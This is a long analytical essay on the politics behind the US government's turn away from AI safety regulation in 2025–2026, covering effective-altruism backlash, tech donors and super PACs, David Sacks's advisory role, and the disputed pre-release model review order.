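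In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he made the decision to leave by himself and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. This fits the evidence fairly well, except for his answer to Fox. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thinks an organised group managed the publicity but that Coxon's fears are sincere. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, objects that no fake grassroots campaign could draw 100 million views in a day. Organisers can help launch a message without being able to make that many people care about it.

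Sacks also complained that Coxon had produced no evidence. Coxon released no documents and said Anthropic was not yet cutting corners, but his main claim was about what AI researchers believe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's agreement supports the claim about researchers' beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true.

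The charge of orchestration spread quickly. On 9 September 2026, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center wrote that the thread looked like the start of a "well-funded PR operation", Townhall reported. Trump may have heard the charge by the next day, when he said he had no concerns about extinction. But he had revoked Biden's safety reporting rule in January 2025, so the charge cannot explain why he first turned against such rules. Later that month, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that his administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading "doom". Critics told her the attacks were a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

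### When officials cited the movement

The clearest case of an official naming effective altruism while punishing someone came on 27 February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he would declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. In a post reproduced in Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". But the dispute was over a contract, and Hegseth would have objected to Anthropic's terms whatever the company's philosophy. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) explains that the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The same day, Trump ordered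 the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology and blamed "Leftwing nut jobs", Breaking Defense reported.

The backlash probably changed an appointment two months later. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. *Third AI leader out in a year*, from Straight Arrow News, says the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The department's official explanation was that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Burns might have kept the job if the Pentagon had not just fallen out with Anthropic, so effective altruism may have had little to do with his removal. CAISI kept its testing agreements under his successor.

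There is less evidence that the movement's unpopularity influenced the larger decisions. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order without mentioning effective altruism. When reports of layoffs at the AI Safety Institute appeared in February 2025, neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had given Fortune a reason. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, since Biden signed his order within weeks of Politico's exposé and his officials kept adding safety work for another year.

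Distrust can still affect policy without appearing in an official statement. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood AI and welcomed safety researchers as neutral experts. Later, an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Meetings lost this way would leave little public evidence. But the same distrust should have affected policy in Britain, where Politico thought researchers linked to the movement largely dominated work on regulating advanced AI. The British government renamed its institute but kept funding it generously.

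Several Trump officials took Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously in April 2026, despite distrust of the company and the government's continuing fight with it over its contract. Sacks and industry leaders got the proposed review weakened by appealing to the race with China.

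## Technology-industry money and the Trump campaign

David Sacks, who later advised Trump, held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June 2024 that brought in $12 million, according to Fortune (2024). Other technology investors endorsed Trump that summer, and several large AI companies gave to his inauguration. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Many of Trump's critics see a plain exchange of industry money for deregulation.

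The order of events can test whether donors bought a policy from Trump. If they did, he should have adopted it after they started paying or courting him. If he had promised it earlier, they were backing a candidate who already agreed with them, and their money mattered only if it helped him win. Donors may also have paid for a chance to argue their case once he was president, which would probably affect the details of his policy more than its direction.

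### What Andreessen and Horowitz wanted

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI and crypto (digital currencies such as Bitcoin). They announced their support for Trump on 16 July 2024 in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). According to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024), their main complaints about Biden concerned taxes, crypto and AI.

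Andreessen called the tax proposal "the final straw". Biden's Treasury wanted to tax very wealthy people at 25% on the yearly rise in the value of their assets, even if they had sold nothing. A founder whose shares gained $40 million on paper could owe $10 million in cash, and might have to sell part of the company to pay. Andreessen thought this would destroy venture capital.

The two investors accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the crypto industry by pursuing companies case by case. Hetzner notes that they did not mention the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, which had given regulators good reason to scrutinize the industry more closely.

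They complained that Biden's AI order would create a cartel. Andreessen predicted "an OPEC of AI", in which a few large companies would control the technology with the government's approval. This was a strange reading of the order's main safety rule, which required reports only on the very largest training runs and not from startups renting an ordinary number of chips.

Andreessen also described a meeting where he and Horowitz warned officials that regulating AI could mean banning kinds of mathematics. He said the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same again. In a later interview, he added that they had told him not to fund AI startups because two or three large companies would dominate the field.

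Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three, said he had been in meetings with the administration and had heard nothing like this, according to TechCrunch. Altman had his own reasons to deny it, so Biden's published policy is better evidence. Two weeks after the endorsement, Biden's Commerce Department recommended against restricting open models, which anyone can download and which startups rely on. Perhaps an official described the government's powers and Andreessen mistook that for a plan. In any case, he had already published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, so the meeting can't have turned him against it.

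Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* argues, more cynically, that the two men mainly wanted access and power. They said they were defending "Little Tech", but Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years.

### Who gave what

Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Most of the figures below for investors and companies come from Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, and Musk's total comes from federal election filings.

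| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than $250 million | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans, mainly his own America PAC |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $7 million | Right for America, a pro-Trump group |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $70 million | Crypto super PACs such as Fairshake |
| Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir | $1 million | America PAC |
| Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, crypto investors | The legal maximum of $844,600, plus $500,000 between them | Trump's campaign committees, and the super PAC that Musk supported |
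| Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia | $1 million each | Trump's inauguration |
| Microsoft | $750,000 | Trump's inauguration |
| Sam Altman | $1 million | Trump's inauguration |
| Tools for Humanity, another Altman company | $5 million | MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, a week before the inauguration |

Musk gave far more than anyone else in the table, but his record on AI safety fits poorly with the theory that donations caused the turn away from it. He signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed. If Trump's AI policy had followed the largest donor's views, it might have included a safety law. Musk also fell out publicly with Trump within five months of the inauguration.

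Andreessen and Horowitz gave ten times as much to crypto groups as to Right for America. Those groups backed candidates from both parties. Fairshake and its affiliates spent over $133 million in the 2024 elections, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026). The crypto industry spent $40 million to help a Republican win Ohio's Senate seat and $10 million on each of two Democrats, in Michigan and Arizona. Puck reported that partners at Andreessen Horowitz gave the maximum individual donation to several pro-crypto Democrats in 2023.

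The rest of the industry was also divided. Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) found that major technology leaders with crypto investments backed Biden. Ron Conway, a well-known early investor in startups, supported Kamala Harris. Employees of the largest technology companies mostly gave to Democrats, as they had for years. Even Horowitz said in October 2024 that he would donate to groups supporting Harris, a friend of his.

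The technology industry leaned Democratic, but in 2024 a few very rich people in it gave Trump very large sums. Their money may have helped him win, though Harris's campaign raised considerably more than his.

### What Trump had already promised

Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI order, about six months before Sacks's fundraiser and seven before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. The Republican platform later repeated the promise, and Andreessen praised Trump for it when he explained his endorsement. The donors therefore chose a candidate who already agreed with them about cancelling the order, which was the largest single act in Washington's turn away from AI safety. Some of them may have lobbied Trump privately in 2023, which election filings would not show, but there is no sign that he had ever supported the order.

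Trump did change his mind about crypto. He said in 2021 that Bitcoin seemed like a scam, and by the summer of 2024 he was promising to protect the industry while its investors raised money for him. Donors may deserve some credit for that change, but he had no earlier policy on AI to abandon.

Horowitz also recalled that Trump, at a dinner before the endorsement, said AI "is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would (CryptoRank). This is a second-hand account from a supporter, and "scary" is vague. But Horowitz wanted fewer rules, so he had little reason to invent the part about AI being scary. The remark suggests that Trump already considered the risk less important than the race with China, but did not dismiss it.

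The companies that built AI had also turned against binding rules before the election. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California safety bill. The institute thinks the companies' apparent support for guardrails fell away as power in Washington shifted towards deregulation. The dates do not quite fit, because OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, when Biden was president and Democrats governed California. A simpler explanation is that the companies supported regulation in principle but opposed it when a legislature was close to passing a bill.

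Eight Democratic members of Congress sided with them, writing to Governor Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy. Industry pressure can therefore help explain weak AI rules under both parties, independently of Trump's campaign.

### Gifts after the election

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the most direct case that the industry's money bought favorable policy. The center, which wants stricter limits on political money, says that the industry began spending heavily in late 2024, focused on Trump's incoming administration, and got clear "returns" in policy. But donations made after the election cannot have bought a promise Trump made a year earlier.

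The inaugural gifts were also small for companies of this size. Altman and the five companies in the table gave $5.75 million in total, about 2% of the $245 million that Trump's committee raised. Each of them had a lot to lose from a hostile president, so $1 million looks more like a cheap way to avoid standing out than payment for a particular policy.

Altman's donations to members of Congress show how uncertain the return on political giving can be. In October 2024 he gave the legal maximum of $3,300 each to two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. Nine months later, Cruz was the main advocate of the proposal to suspend state AI laws, and Blackburn was the senator responsible for its defeat.

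Larger sums followed once the new policy was in place. MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million of it, and the company behind the exchange Crypto.com gave $20 million. OpenAI also spent more than $1.7 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. These payments came too late to have caused the change in policy, but they may have helped sustain it.

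### What the companies asked for and what the Action Plan gave them

If the industry bought access, the results may show in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House had invited suggestions in February and received more than 10,000. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, notes that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Palantir all sent recommendations and later helped pay for Trump's White House ballroom. Massoglia thinks much of the plan echoes the industry's lobbyists.

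The table compares the main requests from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the plan.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | No preemption, but an instruction to agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google | Nothing |
| Faster permits and more electricity for data centres | All three | A long list of measures on both |
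| More use of AI by the government | All three | A long list of measures |
| Government tests of models for national security risks | Anthropic | A request that CAISI run such tests with developers |
| Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic | Stricter enforcement and ways of tracking chips, together with a drive to export American AI |

The companies did well, but Trump's officials fully granted only requests that Biden had also favoured, such as those on data centres and government use of AI. OpenAI and Google got part of what they wanted on state laws. They got nothing on copyright, where a favourable rule could have saved them a lot of money. Trump did, however, say in his speech launching the plan that companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learned from.

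The plan includes a testing proposal from Anthropic, which does not appear among the inaugural donors that Massoglia lists. A match between a request and the plan is therefore weak evidence that money produced the match. A measure that donors wanted and that Trump's officials opposed until the donors paid would be stronger evidence, but the table contains no such measure.

The plan discusses biological weapons and models that their developers cannot explain, so Massoglia's further claim that it sidesteps AI safety is too strong. But the plan did not require companies to do anything about either, which suited the industry well. Access is hard to measure from documents like these. Investors could also influence Trump's policy by joining his administration, as Sacks did.

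### The networks that fought the 2026 midterms

Politicians who never meet a donor can also be influenced if they believe the donor's money could end their careers. The crypto industry demonstrated this in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. AI investors copied the method for the November 2026 congressional elections.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light federal regulation that overrides state laws, and its main donors are Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Its rival, Public First, launched a few months later and supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not be spent on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The condition may matter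 less than it seems, because money for a nonprofit's other work can free its allies to spend more on campaigns.

Both networks had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and many of their advertisements were not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA". An advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The donors were trying to gain allies in both parties, and apparently did not expect an argument for deregulating AI to win votes.

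### How much they spent

Published totals for 2026 range from $44 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted only the two largest groups, and only to the end of June. Gage counted independent expenditures reported to the Federal Election Commission, mostly advertisements for or against federal candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a slightly higher figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also counts crypto spending. Subtracting the $170 million she attributes to crypto leaves about $80 million for AI, in line with her tracker. The figures from NDTV Profit include Public First's own count of its spending.

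| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million | The two largest AI groups, to the end of June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by all AI-focused super PACs, as of 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| About $117 million | More than $63 million by Public First and at least $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
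| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry groups, whether spent or not | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs together | White |

The figures differ most for Leading the Future. Gage gives $27.9 million for the network's whole side of the dispute, about half of what NDTV Profit reports for the network alone. Spending on state elections, including more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, probably explains some of the difference. Staff and other running costs may explain more of it.

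Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, more than any total in the table. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million across all causes, mainly to Republicans.

### Win rates in safe and contested seats

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85%) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still uncalled. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 (59%) won. These rates reflect how the groups picked candidates more than what their money did. A group that backed 45 certain winners and three candidates who lost close races would have a success rate of 94%, even if its money changed no results.

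Leading the Future seems to have favoured safe races. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported this pattern as early as the Texas primaries in March, when the network spent $747,550 on Gober, who won easily, while Public First chose closer races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Fairshake's record shows the effect of favouring safe races most clearly. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

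By Gage's count, Leading the Future's network entered three competitive general elections and lost all of them. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party probably mattered much more than which AI group paid for the advertisements. Two newer groups campaigned against the AI industry's influence, and all 11 candidates they targeted lost, but most of those candidates were Republicans, so the same caution applies.

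Campaign money probably matters more in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters can't go by party and often know little about the candidates. Al Olszewski lost a Montana Republican primary by 30 points after Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 supporting his opponent. "I got crushed," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Advertising alone is unlikely to have produced such a large margin.

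### Four candidates

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for both sides, from election filings, is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

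Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected, and Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the network backed Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the spending on Graham are $3.2 million, $4.1 million or $4.8 million, depending on whether they use official filings or press reports and perhaps on which allied groups they include. By any of these figures, it was the most the network spent on a competitive general election.

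Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law. Wiener ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco, so his victory in November is weak evidence of his bill's popularity. Rutinel's is better evidence, because he won a swing district and made his record on AI central to his campaign. But the Colorado law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, so people who voted for him were not necessarily voting out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI.

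### What voters wanted and what donors can still block

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though this would also include people who were angry about a data centre near their home. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

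The candidates the donors helped did not always take their side. Donalds won in Florida and supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could "destroy our kids".

The industry needs much less from Congress than its opponents do, however, because it only has to stop a bill at one stage. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Donors who want no new law can therefore lose most of the close races and still block legislation with 41 senators or a presidential veto.

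## Venture capitalists as White House advisers

Several technology investors who had backed Trump went to work for him, which let them write policy as well as argue for it. If their advice changed what he did, the turn away from AI safety should have weakened once they left or lost access to him, but it should have changed little if he picked them because they already agreed with him.

### The posts and what they allowed

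David Sacks, co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, was Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto from January 2025 until late March 2026. He ran no agency and didn't need Senate confirmation. His formal power came from the tasks Trump gave him in executive orders. The order of 23 January 2025, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, put him, the science adviser and the national security adviser in charge of writing the AI Action Plan.

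Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, had somewhat more formal authority. He runs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the same order let him and the national security adviser decide which agencies would have a say in the plan. Kratsios was once chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, but he had also served in Trump's first administration and worked for an AI company, so venture capital is only part of his background.

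Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined Kratsios's office as senior policy adviser on AI and worked closely with Sacks. Trump's main AI orders give Krishnan's post no tasks of its own, so his influence is harder to trace.

Scott Kupor, who was a managing partner at the same firm for many years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources department. The job has little to do with AI safety. In June 2026 Trump gave the office one narrow AI task, expanding the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Kupor became more important that October as co-chair of the new "super intelligence" task force, which has 120 days to do its work. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst mistake would be to build regulation on "a static set of knowledge".

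Basu reported that Marc Andreessen has no government job but sits on the president's science council with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Friedberg, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. The council can recommend policies but not issue rules. Sacks stayed on as the council's co-chair after he left his AI post.

### How an adviser changes a policy

Presidents rarely write their own orders. They usually decide whether to sign a text that others have spent weeks drafting, so the drafters settle most of the details. A president may care a lot about staying ahead of China but have no opinion on whether the government should see a new model 30 or 90 days before its release.

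Advisers also choose which outsiders comment on a draft. In spring 2026 the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, consulted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on an AI order and asked their representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. A source quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) said the draft never went through the usual review by other agencies. Some companies may therefore have known more about the draft than much of the government did. Cairncross wanted more oversight than Sacks did, so both sides in the White House could limit consultation to a small group.

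The last person to speak to the president before he decides has a further advantage, because nobody can reply. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) think American AI policy has come to depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last".

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The Senate rejected a suspension of state AI laws in July 2025. That autumn, Republicans in Congress tried to attach preemption of these laws to the annual defence bill, and the White House prepared to act without Congress. On 19 November, Duball reviewed a leaked draft order in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

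The draft executive order reads as if Sacks or someone close to him had written parts of it. Five weeks after he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", the draft blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. It also described California's SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. Trump's officials seldom made such claims about the size of the danger in formal documents.

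The draft order would also have given Sacks new powers. It directed him to write a law overriding state AI laws, as Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* reported, and to work with the head of the Federal Communications Commission on a national disclosure standard for AI models. Nguyen, in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, interpreted this as a bid by Sacks to become the "gatekeeper" of American AI policy.

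Trump signed the order in December. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list the laws that conflicted with national policy and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, much as Ted Cruz had proposed earlier that year.

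*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the signed order, justifies the policy on grounds of national security, the economy and American "dominance". The text was evidently softened after a draft leaked. The signed order omits the draft's passages about speculative risk and regulatory capture, and it exempts child-safety laws from the preemption that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress.

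The order is good evidence that an adviser could supply the method and much of the wording. It is weaker evidence that Sacks supplied the aim, because Trump had already called for a single federal standard when he launched the Action Plan in July. The order also did not end state regulation. In May 2026, Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state AI rules.

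### Sacks's investments

Sacks advised on policies that could affect his own wealth. Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they sell the investment or get a waiver. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that let him work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping his position at Craft Ventures. The White House gave him two ethics waivers, one for crypto and one for AI.

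In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The Times argued that his policies could help those companies. It also noted that the filings did not give the remaining value of his AI and crypto stakes or the dates when he had sold the others. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger" and said that he had already rebutted its accusations in detail. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that his government service had cost him money.

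The number of Sacks's investments is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, because a small software company that uses AI would hardly be affected by whether OpenAI had to report its safety tests. The waivers legally allowed him to work on AI, but they could not remove the financial incentive. The conflict of interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it is not evidence that money produced them, since he could have held the same opinions without any investments.

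### The cancelled ceremony

After Sacks left his post, the White House briefly became much more interested in oversight. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *The White House's policy pivot*, named his exit as one of three causes, along with new AI rules abroad and alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos appeared within weeks of his departure, so the timing cannot show which of the two mattered more.

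Unnamed sources told The Straits Times that early versions of the new order would have required companies to share their models with the government before release. By mid-May the plan was voluntary. Companies could give the government access for up to 90 days, and the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify.

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, still compared the plan to how the government approves drugs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

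Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* (The Decoder), citing The Washington Post, reports that Kratsios, Cairncross and the staff secretary, Will Scharf, had briefed Sacks, who indicated that he could live with it. Sacks began to object the night before the signing. In the morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", according to a senior White House official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

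Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that a review would slow them down in the race with China. He had also warned officials that a voluntary review might become mandatory. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* quotes him saying on his podcast that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because AI companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He accepted that concern about such models was legitimate.

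Trump explained his decision on the record, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead. The account of what Sacks said on the phone is less certain because it comes from unnamed people, and the senior official may have wanted to blame him for embarrassing the staff. But Wiles also told others that Sacks's last-minute call had persuaded Trump, according to people cited in Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

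The claim that Musk and Zuckerberg also talked Trump out of signing is less well supported. Musk said he spoke to the president only after the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the White House delayed the signing partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice.

### The version Trump signed

Wiles, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the order within days, despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped them by telling officials that models would only become more powerful. Meanwhile, Sacks wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". He joined the decisive White House meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump signed the order the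 next day.

Officials had already given up compulsory sharing before Sacks's call. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the May draft nearly identical to the order the White House published. Both texts describe the review as voluntary, and the clause that rules out mandatory licensing is word for word the same in each.

Sacks may have helped bring that about. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Sacks secured a voluntary framework while others were pushing for a mandatory one, and that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, wanted the clause against licensing. The source could have meant the early drafting or a second attempt, in late May, at mandatory review. If the source meant the early drafting, Sacks's work before the call mattered more than the call.

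The main change after the call was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The industry had asked for 14 days, so it got almost four-fifths of the reduction it wanted, though Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) calls the result a compromise. Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right".

For a company that releases a new model every four months, a 90-day review would take up about three-quarters of the time between releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that this is a real burden but think the security benefit outweighs it. A company could also avoid the review by refusing to take part, provided the scheme was truly voluntary.

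Within weeks, it became doubtful that the review was voluntary. After the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, Anthropic and OpenAI began to act as if the order were mandatory, according to people who spoke to The Straits Times. Sacks had predicted that a voluntary review would become mandatory. But the pressure came from export powers that the department already had and could have used even if Trump had not signed the order.

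### Who wanted what

| Official | What they reportedly wanted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Stronger protections and a review before release | Unnamed sources in The Straits Times and WIRED |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Stronger protections, or a compromise that industry could accept | Unnamed sources who disagree, in The Straits Times and TechCentral.ie |
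| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | A voluntary first look at new models | Unnamed sources in TechCentral.ie |
| Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, Pentagon | Tighter restrictions on models like Mythos | Unnamed sources in TechCentral.ie |
| Kevin Hassett, National Economic Council | Approval of models, as for drugs | His own remarks, reported by Kahn |
| Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy | A clause against licensing | One unnamed source in Axios |
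| Michael Kratsios, science adviser | Little regulation | Unnamed sources in The Straits Times |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | No government approval before release | His podcast, quoted in The Straits Times |

The officials' views on regulation did not divide neatly between investors and everyone else. Hassett proposed a licensing system that his deputy wanted to forbid. Michael, a former Silicon Valley executive, wanted to restrict Mythos in May because he feared that China would obtain it, but by October Curi placed him with Sacks among the people wary of new rules. Kratsios may have shared Sacks's general outlook, but he helped brief Sacks on the May draft, and there is no report that he tried to stop the draft.

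### Whether the advisers changed Trump's mind

In May, Trump was about to sign the order but didn't after a call from Sacks, which shows that someone with access to him could change what he did. An open letter in favor of mandatory tests, signed by Steve Bannon and dozens of other Trump loyalists, had less effect that week. But Wiles and Bessent changed the outcome again less than two weeks later. Sacks could delay and weaken a measure that senior officials wanted, but he could not stop it.

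There is also good evidence that Trump needed little persuading. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that he "just hates regulation", and another source said in June that Trump himself had not been keen on the earlier text. In December 2023, a year before he chose Sacks as an adviser, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. His reason for shelving the May order closely matched what Sacks had reportedly just told him, but Trump was already talking about beating China in AI before the 2024 election.

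Trump's preferences may also have shaped the order before it reached him. If officials expected him to reject compulsory rules, they had good reason to drop the mandatory version before he saw it.

Sacks's departure is a weaker test than it first appears, because he still had access to the president after losing his post. He attended briefings on the order in May and could still telephone Trump. The advice from industry changed more in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for slower AI development. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump rejected the idea two days later. If Trump simply followed the most prominent technology executives, he should at least have hesitated. However, other investors were still telling him what he preferred to hear.

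Without the call, Trump would probably have signed a voluntary order with a 90-day review on 21 May. Instead he signed one with a 30-day review on 2 June. The effect of this famous call was modest, which suggests that advisers mostly influenced details within limits Trump had already set. They had more influence where he had no settled view, as in the wording of the December order.

Officials who wanted more oversight faced the same limits. Bessent helped plan an industry-run regulator for AI, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, but the draft executive order to create it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, over the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host whose name had come up for the job of AI czar. Kupor said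 the task force would work on Trump's terms that it must not hold up innovation and that America must stay ahead.

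## Rivalry with China as cause or as justification

David Sacks's main objection to the May 2026 order was that reviewing new models would slow American companies in their race with China, and Trump gave much the same reason for shelving the order. Fear of China may have caused the turn away from AI safety, or officials who disliked regulation anyway may have used China to justify decisions they had already made.

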